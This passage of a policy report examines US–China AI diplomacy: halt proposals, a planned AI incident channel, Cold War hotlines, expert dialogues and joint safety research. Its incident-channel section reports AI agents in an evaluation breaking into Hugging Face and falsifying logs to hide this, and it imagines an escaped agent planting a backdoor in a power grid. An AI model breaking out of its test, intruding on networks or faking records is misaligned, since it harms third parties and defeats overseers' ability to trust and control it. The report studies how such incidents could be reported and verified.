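The researchers admit many of the drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, industry and investors would lose money, and inspections might leak secrets. The agreement could also make it easier for authoritarian governments to abuse their power, though the researchers think racing ahead carries a greater risk of this. They say the United States would lose its technological lead, which many in Washington would consider reason enough to refuse. Beijing might object too, because the United States has a much larger stock of chips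 and could run far more copies of the permitted models.

Whether a halt is justified depends largely on whether superintelligence is as dangerous as the draft assumes. The draft argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, and cites surveys in which many experts estimate the risk at about that level. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller, or that companies can learn to control such systems as they build them, would think the drawbacks of a halt outweigh its benefits.

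The checks also may not work. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first check to fail as limits get lower. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring known chips can't stop a small secret data centre from developing and using new algorithms. The research ban would also require officials to decide which ideas are dangerous, and scientists in both countries would have reason to fear how those officials might use that power.

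A higher limit would be easier to check, and two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. The draft sets a lower limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed to reach a given ability.

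## Official US–China talks and the AI incident channel

The United States and China are far from an agreement that would need inspectors. Since 2023, their governments have started talking about AI, stopped, and started again. In September 2026, they agreed to set up an incident channel to warn each other of serious AI events. Even this channel would require each government to share information it would rather keep private.

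### From Woodside to Washington

In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Woodside, California, to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Technology officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led China's. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. The governments issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

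When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an easy promise, since neither government had proposed letting a machine decide. It also didn't cover AI that detects incoming missiles or recommends targets, which could mislead the humans in control. But both governments included the agreement in their written accounts of the meeting, so each can hold the other to it.

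In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea of talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Many in China doubted Washington's motives. Asia Times (2026) describes state media and commentators who said the Americans wanted to talk because they feared losing the AI race, and that they would tighten controls on Chinese AI anyway.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on September 20, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. They agreed to continue the talks and considered a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Xinhua described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China had used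 the same adjectives for the 2023 nuclear talks, from which the Americans said they had learned nothing new.

The governments published the results of the state visit separately. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
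| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text never uses it. This difference in wording probably has no practical effect, but researchers use the same term for AI far beyond human ability, so the rules for the channel should specify that the channel also covers ordinary systems.

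More seriously, neither text specifies which incidents would justify using the channel or what the governments would tell each other. Berkowitz notes that neither government has made these points clear. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers the dialogue and the channel in three sentences.

China also wants broader talks than those it agreed to. On September 28, a reporter asked whether Beijing had moved towards the narrower American approach, which focuses on AI safety and warnings. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, but that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

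### The Shenzhen understanding

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he wanted the channel to carry rapid warnings about serious incidents and the talks to cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also hoped the governments would exchange their standards for testing large models, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

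Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. According to Mint, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's department was therefore running the AI talks and drafting new restrictions on Chinese AI at the same time. China Daily had complained before the rule came out that Washington was calling for cooperation on AI while limiting technology exports.

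Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

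VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, points out that no written statement released after the meeting contains this understanding. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control but no limits on military systems. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, or Bessent may have inferred much of it from a general remark. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons is therefore still the firmer commitment, although it covers much less.

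Bessent's wording is ambiguous. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of target, while "major military actions" might mean only the order to begin an operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough.

Both armed forces have reasons to prefer a loose answer. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its adversaries. In September the American defence secretary announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Even a precise rule would be hard to check, because outsiders couldn't tell an officer who studies a recommended strike before approving it from one who approves everything.

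The next round of the AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in Taiwan's United Daily News. As of December 4, neither government appeared to have said publicly that the meeting had taken place, and any results are unknown.

### What held the talks back

One way to separate the effects of secrecy from those of rivalry is to ask whether each setback would still have happened if the two governments had known everything about each other's AI. The answers here are judgments because the public evidence is thin.

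| Setback | Part played by secrecy | Part played by rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| No second round after Geneva | Small | Large: each side came with a complaint about the other's conduct |
| No triggers for the channel | Moderate: a list of feared incidents points to weak spots | Moderate: neither wants a duty to report that binds only itself |
| Military understanding left unwritten | Large: neither can see how the other's forces use AI | Large: both want faster decisions in war |
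| No public result from November | Large for the public, unknown for the governments | Possible: the chip rule came 11 days earlier |

Better information would probably not have saved the Geneva talks, because the Americans already knew about the Chinese conduct they objected to, and the Chinese could read the US chip controls. The silence about November keeps the public from learning what happened, but both governments know whether they met, and privacy may have made it easier for them to speak frankly.

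A fifth delay fits neither explanation well. China announced in September that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". They had not finished it by early December, and disagreements among American officials had slowed progress, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

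### How a warning would travel

An incident in 2026 shows how much has to happen before anyone can use a channel. From July 11 to 13, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's incident report says the company found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible.

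OpenAI therefore detected the attack a week after it ended, and the victim noticed first. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, the Chinese government might have had evidence for a week that someone using American servers had broken in, while the US government would not have known there was anything to explain.

The company then has to tell its government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules don't clearly cover an AI agent that escapes into someone else's network. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, but this duty falls on the organisation that was attacked and may not extend to the laboratory whose agent escaped. California requires large AI developers to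 report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, but a break-in to a foreign network that hurt nobody might not count as such an incident.

Next, officials have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. The experts VOA interviewed described different thresholds. Triolo suggests notifying the other country when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A similar breach in China would meet Triolo's threshold, but it might not meet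 Chan's if the agent had only looked at data.

A low threshold for reporting incidents would lead to more disclosures, including embarrassing ones, but it would also give the staff practice. If the channel were reserved for emergencies, the people using it might never have spoken before. The governments could use both thresholds, sending a routine notice for any confirmed intrusion and calling urgently about anything that threatens lives. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks incidents affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

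The message can be short. It should give the time, the systems affected, whether the agent is still active and what the sender has done to stop it. The sender shouldn't wait until it knows the cause, because that could take weeks. The receiving government's engineers then compare the message with their own records and reply with questions.

Bessent and He are both economic officials, so they would need other people to answer those questions and to read server logs at any hour. Triolo expects each government to need dedicated technical staff, either in its existing AI safety institutions or in a new body. CAISI, the US government's testing body, is an obvious candidate. China has several, including the institutes in CnAISDA, its AI safety network, but foreigners may not know which of them can speak for the government.

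After the emergency, the sender should explain what went wrong and what it has changed. Otherwise the other government won't know whether to expect it to happen again.

A faster line would shorten only one part of this process. The total delay is

delay = time to detect + time to report + time to decide + time to send.

In July, the first of these alone took OpenAI a week, so sending the warning in one minute instead of one hour would have made almost no difference.

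### Making "this was not an attack" believable

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a network the company believes is sealed. The agent gets out and breaks into the control computers of a power company in Guangdong over a weekend. It copies passwords and installs a program that would let it return, but the electricity stays on. On Monday, Chinese engineers find the program and trace it to rented servers in the United States.

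A military hacker preparing to cut the power during a war would do much the same. The US government says that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon have broken into American infrastructure for this purpose, which China denies. Chinese officials would therefore be as skeptical of an American denial as US officials are of China's.

Probability theory shows what could change their minds. Evidence helps only if it is more likely to appear after an accident than after an attack:

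odds of accident after = odds before × P(evidence if accident) ÷ P(evidence if attack).

Suppose the officials initially put the probability of an accident at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. A denial alone doesn't change the odds, because Washington would also deny a deliberate attack. But suppose Washington hands over the agent's activity records, and they match the power company's own. If Washington would provide matching records after 80% of accidents but only 20% of attacks, the odds of an accident rise fourfold to 4 to 3, a probability of 57%.

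An early warning would have helped more. If Washington had reported the intrusion before China found it, which might happen after 40% of accidents and 5% of attacks, the odds that it was an accident would have risen another eightfold. With both pieces of evidence, the probability of an accident would be 91%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. It still shows why fast detection matters, since a government that learns of an accident from the victim can no longer give an early warning, which would have been its best evidence.

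To make its account believable, the United States would have to answer several questions:

| Question | What the United States would disclose | What this might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agent? | The company, the test and the servers used | Government contracts with the company |
| What was its task? | Its instructions and a record of its actions | Test methods and hacking abilities |
| Is it over? | Proof of shutdown, and a list of copied passwords and installed programs | How poorly the company controlled the agent |
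| How did it get in? | The software flaw it used | A flaw that American spies might also be using |

None of this requires sharing the model's weights or training methods. The software flaw is the hardest item to share, because Chinese rules in force since 2021 require makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and American officials worry that the information reaches state hackers. Washington might tell the power company how to block the intrusion while saying as little as possible about the flaw, though a good engineer could often work out the flaw from the repair.

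China would also have to disclose which machines the agent reached and when. Without this information, the Americans couldn't be sure they had found everything the agent left behind, but disclosing it would show a rival where the grid is weak. China would also have to say whether it had responded with its own cyber operation, which the Americans might mistake for a new attack.

If China sent its records first, Chinese officials might later suspect the Americans of editing theirs to match. To prevent this, each side could first send a digital fingerprint of its records, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Once each side had the other's fingerprint, they could exchange the records and check that they were unaltered. This would prove only that nobody changed the files after sending the fingerprints. Since the agents in July reportedly falsified logs, the records should come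 from a system the agent involved couldn't reach, such as the cloud provider's.

If a Chinese AI agent had broken into an American power company, Beijing would face the same questions and some further difficulties. Secrecy rules might keep Chinese engineers from discussing the failure with foreigners. American officials would also find it harder to believe that a company had acted without the state. They would have little to compare Beijing's explanation with, because Chinese developers have published so few incident reports.

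A channel could also give attackers an excuse. A government that had planned an intrusion could blame an escaped agent and send forged records. It probably could not do this many times, and the other side could ask that the company stop all similar tests until outside engineers understood the escape. Agreeing to this would make the government's account more credible, because the halt would slow the company's work. But a government might accept that delay to cover up one valuable operation, so even good evidence would leave some doubt.

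### Two Cold War arrangements that worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a direct line in June 1963 and had it working by the end of August. The hotline was a teleprinter link because officials feared that leaders speaking by telephone would misunderstand each other or answer too quickly. Each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the other. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, often passages from literature, to check that the line still worked.

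The hotline's first serious use was in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, the United States sent aircraft from a carrier towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate, the same kind of message as "this was not an attack". The Soviet government passed it on to Egypt. Soviet ships following the American fleet could see where the aircraft went, which made Johnson's message easier to believe. Nobody in Beijing could watch an American company's AI agent in that way, so a message about AI would have to include more evidence.

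The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller dangers. For years, American and Soviet warships had steered at each other to see which would turn away, and some had collided. The agreement barred ships from practising attacks by aiming their guns at one another, and required those watching the other side's exercises to keep out of the way. The navies also agreed on signals to use at sea, reported incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them.

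Dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships became much rarer after the agreement. The two navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts between the countries stopped. Despite the agreement, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

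AI officials could copy the yearly meetings at which naval officers discussed specific cases with their counterparts. The naval rules are harder to copy, because a captain can see another ship pointing a gun at his and knows whose ship it is, while victims of a cyberattack may not know who attacked them or that an AI did it.

### Why calls went unanswered

The United States and China agreed on a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. In 1998 they also signed an agreement on military safety at sea, under which officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters. The hotlines have a poor record in emergencies. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that they had rung for hours in empty rooms.

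On April 1, 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing at a Chinese military airfield. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not reach senior Chinese officials by phone. A Chinese diplomat met him that evening, about 12 hours after the collision. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the US government sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission.

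Secrecy contributed to the delay. The plane carried secret equipment, which the crew tried to destroy and the Chinese wanted to examine. Leaders in Beijing also depended on their own military's account of the collision. But the governments were mainly arguing about whether American planes should spy so close to China's coast, which a quick telephone call couldn't have settled.

On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed much of the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused the call as a protest, and its defence ministry later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

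Secrecy mattered more before the balloon was shot down. China said it was a civilian weather balloon that had blown off course, while American officials said it was for spying. Biden later suggested that Xi had been embarrassed because he hadn't known where it was. If so, the Chinese government could not have given a prompt and accurate explanation even if it had wanted to. Similarly, if an AI company hid an escaped agent from its own government, that government's leaders could not promptly and accurately explain the incident to other countries.

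These silences have at least three causes. First, a Chinese officer usually can't speak for the government until its leaders have decided what to say, so a call to the defence ministry may reach someone with no authority to answer. Second, Beijing suspends contact to show displeasure. It cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and did not agree to restore them until the Woodside summit. Third, Chinese officials have argued that American forces should prevent accidents near China by staying away, and that safety arrangements could make it easier for them to continue their patrols.

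That last objection applies less to AI. An agent's escape is by definition unintentional, so a channel for reporting such accidents wouldn't help either government continue a disputed practice. The other two reasons still apply. An AI incident might most need explaining during a crisis over Taiwan, which is also when Beijing might stop answering.

Some calls have gone through. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack by the United States. General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that none was planned, and called again in January 2021. He later told the Senate that he was trying to calm things down. The two generals already knew each other, and the calls came before any incident had occurred.

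Military contacts have also grown recently. In November 2026 officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communication in Washington, and others discussed unsafe encounters in Shanghai, according to The Korea Times. These officers could tell the AI negotiators what happens when one of them picks up the phone. The negotiators might learn more from the hotline for cyber disputes that Presidents Barack Obama and Xi agreed on in 2015. It was part of a dialogue on cybercrime that lapsed after 2017.

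### Is a limited channel worth having?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. In his view, China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult. An incident channel can still work because it doesn't require either side to slow its AI development. Bessent made a similar distinction when he said keeping humans involved in military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

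The incident channel requires governments to reveal few secrets, because the other side may already know some of what they have to disclose. Even so, Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the governments protect the sensitive information they exchange. If American spies used a Chinese report about an incident at a power company to break into that company, Beijing would be unlikely to send another report.

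Critics can fairly say that the channel is only a symbol until it has triggers and named staff. A firm duty to report would make quiet months reassuring. Suppose one country has a serious AI incident in one month out of ten. If it has no duty to report and never does, a quiet month tells the other side nothing, and the chance of a hidden incident is still 10%. If it reliably reports nine in ten, the chance after a quiet month is

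(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

The benefit of an incident channel therefore comes from each side knowing what the other has promised to report, and having seen it do so. Neither government has published any such promise. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggests starting with easier talks about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Those talks would be useful, but they could go on for years without setting up a channel for reporting incidents.

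A working channel would need little more than a short list of triggers, a duty office in each country with permission to answer before the leaders have met, and a standard form in both languages. The offices could exchange test messages every day and rehearse a case like the Guangdong one every year. The two countries could do most of this without settling their dispute over chips. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced the plan for an incident line before the leaders met in September, so they have had some time to consider who would run it.

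Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If they announce another dialogue without saying which offices will answer the AI incident line, the critics will have a stronger case.

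## Expert dialogues, joint safety research and voluntary disclosure

The American and Chinese governments held no AI talks between the first round in May 2024 and the revival of the talks in 2026, but scientists, lawyers and former officials from the two countries kept meeting. These unofficial meetings don't require an agreement between governments, and participants can explore ideas that diplomats don't yet have permission to discuss. The participants can't commit their governments to anything, so their influence depends on who listens to them at home.

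### Who meets, and how governments hear about it

The best-known expert dialogues are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior scientists from China and the West. One of the main conveners is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Yao signed the first three joint statements, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed two of them, according to the participants' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings, held near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025.

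In Beijing the scientists proposed "red lines", things no AI system should be able to do, such as copying itself without human help or deceiving its creators. To enforce them, they suggested in Venice that developers should have to show their own government that a system won't cross a red line, and that countries could close their markets to developers that ignored global standards, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Under this plan a company could keep its secrets from foreigners, but foreign governments would be relying on another country's regulator. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories also asked for research into independent verification.

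Other meetings are narrower. Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua has long discussed AI and national security with American think tanks. Yale Law School and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences run a dialogue between legal scholars. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian AI company Cohere had also met Chinese experts, twice in Geneva in 2023, with the knowledge of officials in Washington and Beijing.

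The results reach governments mainly through the participants. Singer and colleagues describe Chinese academics as one of the main channels for policy ideas to reach the leadership. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who signed two of the IDAIS statements, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Occasionally a visitor discusses AI with China's leader directly, as former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger did with Xi Jinping in 2023.

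### What the dialogues have changed

Experts can have access to officials without changing what they do. The best evidence of influence concerns the founding of CnAISDA, China's AI safety network. Chinese experts became interested in creating a safety institute after Britain and the United States announced theirs at the 2023 Bletchley summit. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in response to comments by Max Tegmark, a US-based physicist. CnAISDA opened eight months later.

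Contact with foreigners gave these experts a model to copy. But Bletchley was a government summit, so unofficial meetings were only partly responsible. Singer and colleagues also think the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions.

A second case looks stronger at first. In Venice in September 2024, Yao, Xue and others called on governments to prepare for AI emergencies. By December, the standards committee TC260 had drafted an emergency guide for generative AI, and in February 2025 China's new national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) treats these events as signs of a growing consensus.

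The order of events doesn't show that the Venice statement caused the later ones. China has had a national system for managing emergencies since the early 2000s, and Xue was writing about how to improve it in 2021, so the idea may have come to Venice from China.

Historians can point to a letter in which Khrushchev took up a proposal on nuclear testing from a Pugwash meeting. No comparable document about AI has become public. The AI dialogues have produced agreed texts and lasting acquaintances, and have helped spread the idea of a safety institute. There is little evidence so far that they affect what either government or any company does with a dangerous model.

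Chinese and American researchers have also both worked on the International AI Safety Report, a series that governments requested. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser to the 2026 report, but the independent experts who wrote it controlled its content. Negotiators can use the report as a common summary of the evidence, though no government has to act on it.

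### China's counterpart bodies

CnAISDA has taken on at least one task inside China, convening a session in Shanghai in July 2025 at which Chinese companies updated their voluntary safety commitments. The signatories, including five companies that had not signed the earlier version, promised to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". This role gives CnAISDA some standing with the industry, but a foreign visitor who wanted to discuss test results would still learn more from a member institution that runs tests, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

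The World AI Cooperation Organization has a broader purpose. China proposed it in 2025, and governments signed its founding agreement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to a commentary on the Bulgarian site Pogled.info that closely follows Beijing's view. The commentary calls the organisation the first intergovernmental one devoted to AI and says it will help countries coordinate their needs, rules and standards.

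The conference's priorities suggest that China has in mind an organisation focused on developing AI and spreading its use. EIN Presswire's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* reports that officials, business leaders and researchers from more than 100 countries and international organisations took part. It emphasises helping poorer countries build and use AI, and its first three points concern innovation, wider use of AI, and open source. These are reasonable aims, and many governments care more about them than about superintelligence, but they don't require Chinese developers to show anyone their safety tests.

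Members could ask for such information before adopting Chinese models, and a developer that wanted their business might provide it. American officials, though, are less likely to bring their questions to an organisation that China founded. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue held in the same month, is pessimistic, as its title suggests.

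### Publicity, intelligence and academic barriers

Critics suspect that China joins dialogues mainly to look responsible, and the government's apparent motive for backing CnAISDA partly supports that suspicion. Support given for the sake of image can still be useful, because the government may later find it awkward to ignore experts it has promoted. Chinese officials still endorse the experts' main concern. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control, and the authorities released a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The previous version was non-binding guidance, so a better test of Beijing's seriousness is whether it makes any of these measures compulsory.

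Another worry is that dialogues serve as intelligence gathering. Some American supporters of official talks present this as an advantage. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials expect such talks to give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Any dialogue is largely meant to help each side learn about the other, and mutual learning could make both countries safer. But a Chinese engineer who reads that Americans hope to find China's vulnerabilities has good reason to say less, and Chinese officials have a reason not to let the engineer attend. Organisers can reduce the problem by agreeing on topics in advance and excluding unpublished work. Participants would then learn less, but they could speak more frankly about the topics that remained.

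Chinese scholars also have complaints about American conduct. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* reports that 16 Chinese scientific societies published a joint document in 2026 opposing "technological hegemony, academic barriers" and exclusive "small circles". Weeks earlier, their parent body, the China Association for Science and Technology, had withdrawn support from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which had refused papers from certain Chinese scholars and barred them from reviewing others' work because of US sanctions.

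The complaint has force, because Americans who want Chinese AI research to be more open lose a chance to read and question it when Chinese authors can't submit papers. But the sanctions apply to particular institutions, some with military ties, and conference organisers have to obey the law, so NeurIPS is a poor target for the anger. The boycott reduced contact further, including for scholars the sanctions didn't affect.

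Chinese scholars can also question how serious Washington is about safety. CnAISDA opened at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and Fu Ying argued that month that cooperation on AI safety should rise above geopolitics. At the same summit, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Dismissing Chinese statements as publicity overlooks the possibility that the American position gave Beijing little reason to do more.

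### What rivals can study together

Joint research on AI safety is already common, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and it still held that position in the latest complete figures (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

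Joint safety research is risky because it can also make AI more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes several ways this can happen. Developers use human ratings to train a model to behave well, and the same method can train it to repeat propaganda. A test of hacking skills can be used to train a model to hack. Research into how a model works internally, which might one day help prove it is safe, has occasionally led to more efficient designs.

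Safer technology can also encourage people to take more risks. Suppose that an army uses an unreliable AI system in 10 places, and that each has a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year. The expected number of accidents is

10 × 0.02 = 0.2.

If foreign help halves the risk at each site but the army then installs the system in 30 places, the number rises to

30 × 0.01 = 0.3.

American officials had a similar worry about permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. They feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness. The United States had shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union in the 1960s. American and Soviet experts already knew one another, which RAND considers one reason the sharing worked.

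RAND concludes that the United States should probably avoid technical cooperation with China on AI and instead discuss matters such as risk management, red lines and incident reporting. Chinese researchers might discover most American techniques on their own, but RAND thinks a lead of even a few months could matter. It also says Americans could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of it.

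Bucknall and colleagues accept some cooperation on technical research. They assess four kinds of research by asking whether cooperation would advance AI in general, help a rival more than oneself, expose other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

| Subject | Why work together | Main danger | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Both sides can trust the tools | One side hides a flaw that lets it cheat | Better |
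| Safety protocols and standards | They mostly record what both already know | Countries push rules that favour their own companies | Better |
| Shared software and computing power | Researchers can reuse one another's work | Someone uses them to build stronger AI, or tampers with them | Harder |
| Evaluations | Each side can interpret the other's results | Methods that reveal a model's full ability may also improve it | Harder |

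The case for verification is convincing because a tool that confirms how much computing power a training run used doesn't make the model any better. Designing such a tool may require knowledge of a rival's chips, but engineers could build some tools to work with any chip. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find hidden flaws. RAND's caution makes more sense for techniques that change how a model behaves.

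Risk also varies widely within each category. Among evaluations, two laboratories could safely compare how often their models repeat false claims, but comparing tests for biological weapons would be much riskier because the questions alone might teach someone what to look for. Much safety research is already public, so a formal project adds risk only if it gives a rival unpublished information.

### The same words in both countries

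Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for shared ground in what governments and companies had written. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, company papers and model reports. Researchers read them in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or rule each concerned. Two authors then rated the overlap between the countries on each subject as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were important differences, and weak if most of it pointed to different ideas.

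The two countries overlapped strongly on two of eight kinds of risk: unreliable systems, and users' lack of information about the AI they are dealing with. They overlapped moderately on five, including dangerous capabilities and weak cybersecurity, and weakly only on privacy. They agreed less about what to do. Both wanted to consult companies and experts and to use AI to improve safety, but their overlap was weak on risk assessment, legal liability and the disclosure of information.

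Chinese and American documents can use the same words for different practices. Both mention dangerous chemicals, for example, but CAICT, the state research institute, tested for them under "content security", a heading that also covered gambling and pornography. Such a test checks whether a model produces forbidden text. President Biden's executive order on AI addressed whether a model makes a chemical weapon easier to build than existing tools do, so a model that passes one kind of test could still fail the other.

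The study is more useful because it left out international declarations, so its documents mostly show what each country told its own people. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that it has weaknesses. They did not measure statistically how consistently different readers sorted the passages. About 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. One Chinese draft standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later version left them out. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, so he has an interest in finding that dialogue is worthwhile.

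Overlap of this kind can show that officials on both sides have thought about a problem and have words for it, but not that anyone follows the documents or that the subjects with the most agreement deserve the most discussion. The weak result on disclosure may be the most useful, because an incident channel or a joint limit on training would depend on disclosure.

### What either side could disclose first

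Neither country has to wait for an agreement before it publishes more. The possible steps differ in what they reveal and what they cost.

| Step | What outsiders would learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Which dangers would make a company delay or stop | Embarrassment if the company later weakens it |
| Publish test results | How dangerous a model is, and how well its safeguards work | Lost customers, and a target for rivals to aim at |
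| Report incidents | How systems fail in use | Lawsuits and exposed security flaws |
| Admit foreign evaluators | Whether the published results are right | Staff time and a risk of theft |
| Pass binding rules | What every covered company must do | Slower releases |

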